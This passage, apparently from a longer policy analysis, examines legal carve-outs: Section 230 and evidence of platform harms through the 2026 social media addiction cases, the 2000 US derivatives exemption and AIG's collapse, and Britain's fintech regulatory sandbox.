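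The largest study of American notices is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They drew a random sample from 108 million takedown requests made over six months, most of them sent by automated systems to Google's search engine, and checked more than 1,800 by hand. In 4.2 percent, the targeted material was not a copy of the work the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. Nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity, though many of those would have turned out to be sound. The researchers also interviewed platforms, several of which admitted removing material in doubtful cases to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

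The safeguards give wrongly accused users little help. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, got it restored within weeks, but her suit over the false notice lasted until a settlement in 2018, longer than most people would pursue a claim. The Ninth Circuit held in her case that an owner must consider whether a use is lawful before complaining, but that an honest belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if it is unreasonable.

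Copyright owners complain about the opposite problem. A removed film can reappear within minutes, and they must then send another notice. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the balance had tilted against them. Both complaints can be true, since a system that handles hundreds of millions of requests can remove lawful material and still miss much of the piracy.

YouTube went beyond what the law required by building Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works and lets owners block a match or take its advertising revenue. In the first half of 2021, owners made about 722 million claims through it. Users disputed fewer than 1 percent of the claims and won 60 percent of those disputes, or about 2.2 million mistaken claims. The conditions on the copyright safe harbor gave a rich platform a reason to build a detection system, while Section 230 created no comparable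 legal pressure to detect harassment or threats.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Evidence that platforms hurt people is much easier to find than evidence that Section 230 caused the harm. The best early study of platforms' effect on mental health is *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other colleges in stages, which created a natural experiment. The economists combined the dates Facebook reached each college with a large national survey of student health, and compared changes in students' answers at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

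Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that earlier research attributes to losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggests that the cause was social comparison, with students coming to believe that others were happier or more popular than they were.

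The study's design is strong because students did not choose when their college got access to Facebook. It cannot show the effect of Section 230, however, because the same law applied to colleges with and without Facebook. Courts probably would not have prevented the harm even without Section 230, since a photograph of a good party is not libelous and no one could have sued over it.

Early Facebook had no algorithmic feed and no "like" button, so the result may not carry over to Instagram or TikTok. But a later experiment found an effect of similar size. Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,700 users in 2018 and paid a randomly chosen group to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. The typical participant still wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that research had not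 shown social media to change adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some features could harm some young people.

Since 2000, EU law has given hosts a narrower shield, which they lose if they know about illegal content and fail to act. European teenagers nevertheless use the same apps with the same feeds, which suggests that the *Zeran* rule is not the main cause of compulsive use. The comparison is rough, because the companies designed their products mostly in the United States, under American law.

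### Craigslist and Backpage

The classified-advertising site Craigslist began opening an "erotic services" section in 2002, at different times in different cities, and sex workers used it to find and screen clients indoors. Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp compared cities before and after the section opened and estimated in a widely quoted working paper that it had reduced the female homicide rate by up to 17 percent.

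That number is hard to believe. A 2006 study by Devon Brewer and colleagues estimated that sex workers made up 2.7 percent of female homicide victims in the United States, so preventing every one of those killings would lower the rate by only 2.7 percent. Even if the true share were three times as high, the section would have had to save many women who were not sex workers. The working paper also relied on comparing cities that Craigslist entered early with cities it entered late, and trends in the two groups may already have differed. One version was titled *Craigslist Reduced Violence Against Women*. When the three economists re-examined the question for journal publication, they changed the title to *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* Moving indoors could well make sex work safer, but this evidence does not establish how many lives it saved.

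In 2009 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit by the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, who wanted Craigslist to close its adult services section. The company closed it the next year anyway, under reputational pressure from state attorneys general and the press.

Many of the advertisements moved to Backpage, which was much less sensitive to bad publicity. Three women sued it, alleging that traffickers had sold them through its advertisements from the age of 15. They claimed that Backpage had designed its posting rules to help traffickers avoid the police. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston held that Section 230 barred the claims even if the allegations were true, and suggested that any remedy would have to come from Congress.

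Senate investigators then used a subpoena to get the kind of internal records the women might have obtained if their suit had continued. They reported in January 2017 that Backpage had programmed its system to delete words such as "lolita" and "teenage" from advertisements and then publish the remaining text. This hid evidence of a child's age while the company kept the fee. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told the Senate that 73 percent of the suspected child trafficking reports it received from the public involved Backpage.

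This case is the strongest evidence of harm from Section 230 itself, because the women lost on Section 230 grounds and the misconduct stayed hidden longer. But the immunity never applied to federal crimes. In April 2018 federal agents seized the site, and prosecutors charged its managers under older laws on money laundering and on using interstate commerce for prostitution. Prosecutors could have tried this years earlier. Nobody knows how many victims an earlier closure would have spared, since some traffickers would have used other sites, as they did after the seizure.

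### Removing part of the shield in 2018

Congress responded to Backpage with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which President Trump signed five days after the seizure of the site. It created exceptions to Section 230 for federal civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. The law also made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

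Platforms reacted to FOSTA before anyone had enforced it. Within days of the Senate's vote, Craigslist closed its entire personals section, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking, and Reddit banned several forums about paid sex. As in the copyright example, the incentives favored removal. The personals section earned Craigslist little or nothing, and one prosecution could have ruined the company.

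The GAO reported in June 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the new crime once in almost three years, against the operator of a site called CityXGuide. No court had awarded a victim civil damages under the new provision. Since 2014, prosecutors had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms, usually on familiar charges such as racketeering and money laundering. The GAO also found that the market had scattered after Backpage closed. Some sites moved their servers abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

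Civil suits have since become slightly more useful, but only in limited circumstances. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled against people who sued Reddit over sexual images of children, holding that they had to show Reddit itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking. But in 2023 the Seventh Circuit let a victim sue the software company Salesforce over its work for Backpage.

Hacking//Hustling, a group run by sex workers, surveyed 98 online sex workers for *Erased* (2020). About 72 percent said their finances had become less stable after FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited respondents through its own networks, and people who had suffered were probably more likely to answer. The survey also could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of Backpage's closure the same week. But the reported harms are what one would expect when workers lose the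 means to advertise and check clients' references.

FOSTA is weak evidence of what repealing Section 230 would do, because it changed the law for only one kind of conduct and the largest offender had already closed. It is better evidence of how platforms respond to a vague criminal risk. Platforms closed services at once, but the law was rarely used as intended, to prosecute traffickers' partners and compensate victims.

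### Suing over the design

Since 2022, families, schools and states have taken a different route around Section 230 by suing over how companies design their apps. They argue that endless feeds, autoplaying videos and constant notifications are a company's own choices, as the speed filter was in *Lemmon*. By June 2026, more than 3,300 such suits against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's parent company were pending in California's state courts, and about 2,400 in a federal court there, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026).

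The first of these lawsuits to reach a jury verdict was brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. After a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found in March that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta said teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

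Meta asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict. It argued that Section 230 applied because the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some force, because an endless feed would not be addictive without content. Kuhl rejected it in June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of the content, and noted that she had repeatedly told jurors to leave content out of their decision. It is unclear whether jurors can do that. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July; YouTube had argued at trial that it isn't a social media platform (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

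The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had applied Section 230 differently. In 2023 she ruled in the individual plaintiffs' cases that it barred design claims over the endless feed and the lack of daily time limits or night-time blocks, because these were decisions about publishing users' posts. She allowed claims over weak age checks and parental controls, and she refused to let Meta appeal that ruling before a trial. She later let claims by states and school districts proceed, though she found that Section 230 limited those too, and Meta and TikTok appealed these later rulings. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals as premature. It held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid being sued, so Meta would have to wait until after a final judgment to appeal. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 covers product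 design, as Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

That ruling allowed California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey to take Meta to trial in Oakland eight days later. They accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws, and the trial also covered a claim by 29 states that Meta had illegally collected children's data. Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final decision with advice from an eight-person jury (Bansal 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Section 230 was a weaker defense here because a company's misleading statements to parents about safety are its own speech.

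The trial lasted about a week. On August 26 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states and several territories, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The maximum is about 8.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered very unlikely (Ortutay 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

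The design changes may matter more than the money. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) lists a combined limit of two hours a day for children on Instagram and Facebook, with required breaks after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must also block children's access from midnight to 6 a.m., stop notifications during school hours, improve its age checks, and limit beauty filters and visible "like" counts. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work. The time limits last five years, but if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit becomes one hour a day on each platform for ten years.

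These are some of the features that Gonzalez Rogers had ruled individuals could not sue over. A credible threat of liability for deception and data collection thus produced limits that a court might never have ordered. The condition about rivals shows why Meta had not adopted these limits alone. If one app cuts children off after two hours, they can open another, and the first company loses the advertising revenue.

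| Case | Result in 2026 | Position in early November |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million verdict in March; judge ordered a $567 million youth mental health fund in August | Meta said it would appeal the verdict |
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict in March | Both companies appealing |
| States against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion in August | Judge approved |
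| Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million in September | Settled |
| Two teenagers against four companies | Confidential settlements by early November | Settled |

Judges chose cases like K.G.M.'s as samples, to help both sides estimate the value of the rest. If all 3,300 suits in the California courts ended in a $6 million award, the total would be about $20 billion, but one verdict is weak evidence of how many would succeed. Since that verdict, the companies have settled the sample cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor interviewed in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), points out that this leaves everyone without the data the trials were meant to supply. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies have decent defenses, because it is hard to prove that one feature caused one person's illness,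 but do not trust juries to follow those arguments.

Settlements also keep internal documents out of court, and in this industry the company itself is often the one that measured the harm. The public learned in 2021, from documents that a former employee gave to *The Wall Street Journal*, that Meta's researchers had found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. A remedy came five years after that report, and nobody yet knows whether it works. The appeals in K.G.M.'s case could still restore much of the shield. The first trials in lawsuits brought by school districts should begin in February 2027.

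### The case for keeping the shield

Many critics of the verdicts have no sympathy for Meta. *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), published by Techdirt, a technology news site that has long defended Section 230, opens by calling Meta "a terrible company" and warns readers to consider what else they are cheering for. These critics worry that a feed's design cannot be separated from the speech in it, so a plaintiff could turn almost any complaint about a post into a complaint about the feature that displayed it.

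Defenders of Section 230 mainly argue that moderation depends on its liability shield. Without it, a platform could avoid liability by not reviewing content, as CompuServe did, or by deleting anything risky, as Craigslist did in 2018. The Multatuli experiment and the copyright notices support the prediction that platforms would delete too much. The prediction that they would stop reviewing content is harder to test, because no large American platform has operated without the shield since 1996. Most platforms would still moderate to some extent, because advertisers and users dislike offensive material.

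Defenders have a stronger case when it comes to small platforms. In 2009 a judge ruled against Universal Music and found that Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube, qualified for the copyright safe harbor. Legal costs had already drained the company, and it went bankrupt a few months later, before the Ninth Circuit upheld its victory. YouTube faced a similar $1 billion suit from the media company Viacom, but its owner, Google, could pay its lawyers. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, has estimated that even an early dismissal costs between $15,000 and $80,000 and that a case that reaches the exchange of evidence can cost several hundred thousand, amounts a forum run by volunteers cannot pay often.

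This makes the Ninth Circuit's August ruling more worrying for small sites than for Meta. The EFF, a digital-rights group, explains that immunity from suit lets a defendant get out of a case as early as possible and appeal immediately if the trial judge refuses. A defendant with only a defense to liability may have to pay for a whole trial before an appeals court corrects a mistake. Judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start, and most Section 230 cases have ended that way.

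These arguments justify protecting platforms from liability for posts they do not know about and for imperfect moderation. They are less convincing as a defense of the results in *Herrick*, where the company had been warned repeatedly about one man's harassment, and in the Backpage case, where the site allegedly helped the traffickers. A rule that removed protection only after a court had found a post unlawful would address much of the *Zeran* judges' concern about false complaints. But it would have been too slow to help Herrick, and any faster rule would lead to some wrongful takedowns.

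## Derivatives: the US exemption of 2000

The derivatives that Congress exempted in 2000 were private contracts, and often only the two firms that had signed one knew its terms, whereas anyone could read the posts that Section 230 let platforms leave up.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of wheat or whether a company repays its debts. Futures are standardized derivatives that trade on exchanges, where prices are public and both sides must post collateral. Two parties, usually a bank and a large customer, arrange an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative privately. Most of these contracts are routine. A company with a variable-rate loan, for example, can use an interest-rate swap to fix its payments.

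### How a credit default swap works

Credit default swaps were the derivatives that did the most damage in 2008. For example, a bank that owned a $100 million bond backed by mortgages might pay a seller $120,000 a year to cover the loss if the bond defaulted. If it defaulted and investors recovered only 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would owe $60 million. The contract resembles insurance, but the buyer doesn't have to own the bond, and in the 2000s no insurance regulator made the seller keep a reserve.

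If the seller signs the same contract on 100 different bonds, it takes in $12 million a year, nearly all of it profit while no bond defaults. If five default on the same terms, it owes $300 million, or 25 years of fees. A seller that has already paid out the fees as dividends and bonuses can't pay, and the banks that thought they had passed on the risk still have it.

The seller can run out of cash before any bond defaults, because many contracts require it to hand over collateral if the bonds lose value or a rating agency downgrades the seller. If the market price of all 100 bonds falls by 20 percent, the seller may have to find $2 billion at once.

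### The proposal of 1998

American law generally prohibited futures trading outside approved exchanges, so if a court decided that a swap was a future, the party losing money on it might be able to get out of the contract. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, exempted swaps between large or wealthy parties from most of the law. It kept its powers over fraud and manipulation, and it did not exempt standardized contracts.

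Brooksley Born, who became head of the CFTC in 1996, thought the market was outgrowing that arrangement. In its 1998 request for comments, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, the CFTC noted that some contracts were becoming standardized and that government auditors had identified 360 substantial losses by customers. It asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

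Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), objected the same day. In a statement released by the U.S. Treasury Department (1998), they expressed "grave concerns" and offered to pursue legislation. They had already tried privately to dissuade Born. According to meeting notes published in POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, Rubin did not dispute the substance of what the CFTC was doing but wanted a "better way to proceed".

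The legal worry behind the exemption was reasonable. The CFTC had no power to exempt futures on individual securities, so if it implied that credit default swaps were futures, it might make existing contracts unenforceable. That worry justified declaring the contracts valid, but Congress could have done so while still requiring firms to report them.

The Treasury proposed a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) urged senators to consider the bill very carefully. Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with more than $1 trillion in derivatives by face value, came close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 financial firms to put $3.6 billion into it. In October, Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until the following March. Born left office in 1999.

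### The working group's advice

Congress had asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a panel of the four main financial regulators, for advice. By the time they finished, William Rainer had replaced Born. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the regulators unanimously recommended excluding most financial swaps from futures law. They saw "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulating swaps as futures. They argued that the customers were sophisticated and that most dealers belonged to banks or brokerages that federal agencies already supervised.

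The regulators also identified private discipline as the main protection against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure brings down others. They expected dealers' trading partners to refuse to deal with reckless firms. They knew that a few dealers belonged to insurance, finance or energy companies, which banking and securities regulators did not supervise. Because these dealers had a small share of the market, the working group recommended only continued monitoring. One of the agencies that endorsed the report, the Office of Thrift Supervision, later became the federal supervisor of the insurance company AIG.

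The industry also wanted the exclusion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, firms considered the old law an obstacle to innovation and warned of foreign competition.

### What Congress removed

Congress passed the *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* in December 2000 as part of an omnibus spending bill. Jickling notes in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* that the bill was the last act of the outgoing Congress. One of the Act's stated purposes was "to promote innovation for futures and derivatives and to reduce systemic risk". Its drafters expected legal certainty to achieve both.

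| Protection | Futures on an exchange | Swaps under the 1993 exemption | Financial swaps after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of trades | Required | Not required, though the CFTC could try to add it | Neither the CFTC nor the SEC could require it |
| Collateral or reserves | Required | Left to the parties, though the CFTC could try to add rules | Left to the parties |
| Policing of fraud and manipulation | CFTC | CFTC | SEC only, for swaps based on securities |
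| Standardized contracts | Normal | Not covered by the exemption | Covered |

The exemption applied to private trades among institutions and wealthy individuals. Congress also exempted many trades in energy and metals. The working group had advised against this because traders could manipulate those markets more easily.

Congress also barred states from applying their gambling and bucket-shop laws to the exempted swaps, though states could still enforce general laws against fraud. Bucket shops let customers bet on prices without buying anything, much like buying a credit default swap on a bond one doesn't own. Bank supervisors could still examine the swaps of the banks they oversaw, but no agency could see who owed what to whom across the whole market.

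### AIG

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, reported that the face value of the world's OTC derivatives (the amount used to calculate payments) grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Their market value was then $20.3 trillion, about 3 percent of face value. Credit default swaps grew fastest, from $6.4 trillion in face value at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion three years later.

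The exemption doesn't obviously explain this growth. According to CFTC figures from 1998, interest-rate and currency contracts had been growing by about 45 percent a year under the older exemption. After 2000 the whole market grew by about 30 percent a year. Growth was only about 9 percent a year between 1998 and 2000, so settling the legal dispute may have helped, but the slowdown may also reflect the launch of the euro, which removed the need for many currency contracts.

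AIG was one of the dealers outside banking and securities regulation. Its London-based unit, AIG Financial Products, used its parent's high credit rating to build a derivatives portfolio with a face value of $2.7 trillion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). A much smaller part of the portfolio, $79 billion of credit default swaps on mortgage-related securities, ruined it. Because of the rating, customers did not ask AIG for collateral at the start. AIG's model gave a 99.85 percent chance that the safest-looking slices would suffer no real loss, so the company set aside no money to cover losses.

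In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked AIG for $1.8 billion in collateral. Several senior AIG executives told the commission they hadn't known that the contracts allowed such demands. The two firms argued for months about how much the securities had fallen in value, because there was no public market price to refer to.

Customers protected themselves by demanding cash from AIG. The working group had relied on this kind of private discipline, but it came late, and the combined demands drained the company's cash. On September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled its customers to demand still more. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

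Government commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve recovered their money by the end of 2012, with a gain of about $22.7 billion, but taxpayers had carried the risk of large losses. Banks that had bought protection from AIG got paid in full.

Officials had to make these decisions with very little information. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Regulators also didn't know who would lose how much if AIG collapsed, so they couldn't judge whether the banks would survive, and letting AIG fail would have put the whole financial system at risk.

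### Did the exemption cause the crisis?

Six of the inquiry commission's ten members blamed derivatives for a large part of the crisis and called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They argued that credit default swaps made mortgage securities look safe, which helped sell them. Traders also used the swaps to build synthetic securities, which contain no mortgages and pay out according to how mortgage securities perform. Investors could lose money several times over on the same bad loans. The commission found that Goldman's synthetic products were based on more than 3,400 mortgage securities, 610 of which were used at least twice.

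The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the exemption let AIG get away with its risky behavior, because state regulators could not regulate swaps that were similar to insurance (Insurance Journal, 2011). *Deregulation* (Born, 2011) also lists the enormous deregulated derivatives market among the gaps that led to the crisis. Gary Gensler, who had supported the 2000 law as a Treasury official and headed the CFTC after the crisis, told the commission in testimony published by the CFTC that derivatives had "played a central role".

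Three of the four dissenting members rejected single-cause explanations. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011) listed ten essential causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble and a housing bubble. They stressed that housing prices had also soared in European countries with different financial rules. Holtz-Eakin later told the House Financial Services Committee that only a handful of derivatives were involved, namely complex mortgage securities and AIG's swaps. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy.

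The dissenters are right that the losses began with mortgages that millions of Americans could not repay. Those losses would have existed without swaps, since a swap only moves a loss between its two parties. Kohlhagen (2010) argues that credit default swaps had no role in causing the crisis and even delayed it, because AIG sold about $80 billion of them on mortgage securities in 2005 and 2006. But a delay can make the eventual loss larger if lenders keep making bad loans.

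Swaps on Lehman also turned out to be much less dangerous than people feared. When Lehman failed, a central registry had recorded about $72 billion of them. Most firms had both bought and sold protection, so their positions largely offset each other and only $5.2 billion had to change hands.

AIG was different because it had mostly sold credit default swaps, but swaps were only part of its problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes AIG's failure about equally to the swaps and to other mortgage investments. AIG's own figures for the last months of 2008 support this. About $49.5 billion of the government's money went to settling or backing the swaps. Another $43.7 billion went to firms that had borrowed bonds from AIG, mainly from its life insurers. AIG had invested much of those firms' cash collateral in mortgage securities, which it couldn't sell fast enough when the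 firms wanted their cash back. State regulators supervised the life insurers, so regulation alone did not keep AIG from taking too much mortgage risk there too.

The 2000 law mattered because it removed the threat that a court would cancel swap contracts and the possibility that a later CFTC chair would ask for reports. The exemption's defenders also argue that it changed little, because the CFTC had already exempted most swaps in 1993. But Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* argues that many swaps had become standardized by the mid-1990s and might have fallen outside that exemption. Credit default swaps were in even more doubt, since the CFTC could not exempt futures on individual securities.

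It is less clear that anyone would have used that possibility. The CFTC under Rainer had supported the exclusion, and the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators had ample powers they chose not to use. The Office of Thrift Supervision could examine AIG's London unit because AIG owned a savings bank, but it did not act in time.

A reserve requirement might not have worked either, because American bank rules at the time required only 1.6 percent for securities with top ratings. On AIG's $79 billion of mortgage swaps, that would have been about $1.3 billion, too little to deter AIG and far too little to save it. An 8 percent reserve, the standard bank requirement for an ordinary loan, would have tied up $6.3 billion. If AIG had charged the $120,000 fee from the earlier example, the swaps would have earned about $95 million a year. That would have added only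 1.5 percent a year to whatever the reserve earned in safe bonds, and AIG would probably have used the money for something else.

Mandatory reporting is more likely to have made a difference, because it would not have depended on regulators judging the risk correctly in advance. A list of trades would have shown one company selling protection on $79 billion of mortgage securities and buying almost none. Even Hennessey and his fellow dissenters included officials' fear of a large firm's sudden failure among their ten causes of the crisis, and officials could have better judged whether that fear was justified if they had known who owed what. The exemption probably made the panic of September 2008 worse, but the United States would have had a serious housing bust and recession even without it.

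### The Dodd-Frank reversal

Congress reversed most of the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, twelve years after Born's proposal. Standard swaps must now go through a clearinghouse, a company that stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both at the start and as prices move. Dealers must register, and they must usually trade the standard contracts on regulated platforms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012) explains that a business hedging its ordinary commercial risks can skip clearing, but even exempt trades must be reported. Congress did not restore the states' role, and they still may not regulate swaps as insurance.

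Mandatory clearing began in 2013. According to the Bank for International Settlements, clearinghouses guaranteed 55 percent of credit default swaps by the end of 2017, up from 17 percent in 2011. The market had also shrunk, to under $10 trillion in face value. Much of that decline came from firms canceling contracts that offset each other, so risk fell by less than face value did.

Clearing addresses the weakness that ruined AIG, because a seller has to put up money before anything goes wrong. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, as the working group warned in 1999. The large clearinghouses kept operating through the market panic of March 2020, but they demanded roughly $300 billion in extra collateral when cash was already scarce.

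Reporting took longer to become useful. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives trades known as the "London Whale". The next year Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, revealed that the agency's staff could not find those trades in the data that firms were now sending. Greenberger, who had run the CFTC division that worked on Born's proposal, argues in *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy* (2018) that big American banks also used a footnote in CFTC guidance to move swaps to foreign subsidiaries that the rules did not cover.

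Dodd-Frank gave swaps on individual stocks to the SEC, which was slower to write its rules. In March 2021 Archegos, a private investment firm that managed Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed after using such swaps to build positions of about $160 billion through several banks. Archegos had lied to the banks about its positions, and none of them could see how much it had bought through the others. The banks together lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse. The SEC's requirement to report those swaps took effect in November 2021.

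## Financial technology: regulatory sandboxes since 2016

A regulatory sandbox is a much more cautious carve-out than the derivatives exemption, because it relaxes the rules for only a few chosen firms, for a limited time, while the regulator watches how they treat their customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016, and more than 50 countries have copied it.

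The FCA aimed its sandbox at firms selling financial technology, or fintech, such as payment apps and automated investment advice. It hoped to get new ideas to market faster, help innovators raise money, and have more products tested. It also wanted to build consumer protection into new products during their design.

### How a firm gets in and out

A British firm needs authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to offer regulated financial services. This is hard for a start-up to get, because investors are reluctant to fund an unauthorized firm, and a firm without money or customers finds it hard to show that it should be authorized.

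The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the sandbox's first year. To be admitted, a firm had to do or support financial business in the UK, offer a genuinely new product that stood to benefit consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to start. The FCA ran two six-month test periods a year, admitted a cohort of firms to each, and gave each firm its own case officer.

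The FCA used restricted authorization more than any other tool. A firm still had to show that it was competent and financially sound, but only as far as a small test required, and it accepted legally binding limits, for example on the number or type of customers. The FCA could also waive one of its own rules, give the firm guidance on how a rule applied to it, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action over the test.

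Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance or run a trading venue mostly could not get into a sandbox because they could not meet the initial requirements, even for a small trial. Some became intermediaries instead and found an established insurer to carry the risk.

The FCA also agreed safeguards with each firm to suit its product. When software gave financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked it. Many firms that sent money abroad using a digital currency had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95 percent of its value interest-free, and the FCA made the firm hold extra capital to cover that promise. Every firm needed a plan for ending its test at any point with minimal harm to customers. One firm used its plan because too few customers signed up.

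Laka, a bicycle insurer, shows how informal guidance, restricted authorization and a cap on premiums can work together. Its customers pay at the end of each month, and the price depends on the claims Laka settled that month. If 1,000 customers make claims worth £5,000, each owes £5, but if thefts push claims to £60,000, each owes £60, a bill that would be hard to budget for. The FCA told Laka informally which regulated activities it would be carrying out, and Laka used that advice to apply for a restricted authorization. It also capped the premium. With a £20 cap, the customers would pay £20,000 in total in the bad month, and the insurer behind the scheme would have to cover the other £40,000. Laka later got full authorization and expanded.

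The cap removed the most obvious danger to customers without undermining the idea, and Laka moved to the ordinary rules when its trial ended. This carve-out is hard to fault, but the FCA chose to publish the example, so it may not be typical.

### The regulator's own figures

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50 firms. By October 2017, 41 of them had tested or were testing, and the other nine had dropped out for reasons such as failing to find a partner. About 90 percent of the firms that finished a test in the first cohort were moving toward a wider launch, and about a third of that cohort had changed their business model significantly after seeing how customers behaved.

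Some of the trials produced good results for customers. One firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer arrived within an hour, and the firm's rates were better than those of all the competitors it checked. In a trial by HSBC and a start-up called Pariti, customers who used automatic saving rules saved about 20 percent more than similar people outside the trial.

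The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) compared accepted and rejected firms. Of the 24 companies that tested in the first cohort, 76 percent were still active in the UK after about two years, against 57 percent of rejected applicants. The gap amounts to only four or five companies. The FCA had also chosen the firms that were readiest and had the clearest benefit for consumers, and such firms would probably have lasted longer anyway.

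The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how each firm would have fared without help and that isolating the effect of its support was very challenging. It also counted faster processing of sandbox firms' applications as a success. The average insurance intermediary entering the sandbox got a decision in about 60 percent of the usual time, but the FCA acknowledged that this figure leaves out the weeks of help the firm received before it applied.

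### Firms that got in sooner and later

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) makes a better comparison, between firms already in the sandbox and firms that entered later. Firms entered in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. For example, a firm that entered in July 2018 can serve as a comparison during 2017 for one that entered in November 2016. The FCA eventually chose both, so if the earlier entrant raised more money in 2017, the reason cannot simply be that the FCA picks better firms.

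The economists applied this method to 56 start-ups. Firms that had entered a sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital over the next two years, or about $700,000, than firms that had yet to enter. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6 percent. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry and had faded after about two years.

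The second of these numbers is easier to trust than the first. In 94 percent of the quarterly observations, the firm raised nothing, so the economists took the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With that many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on the unit used to count the money. Other statistical methods also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the result is not in doubt.

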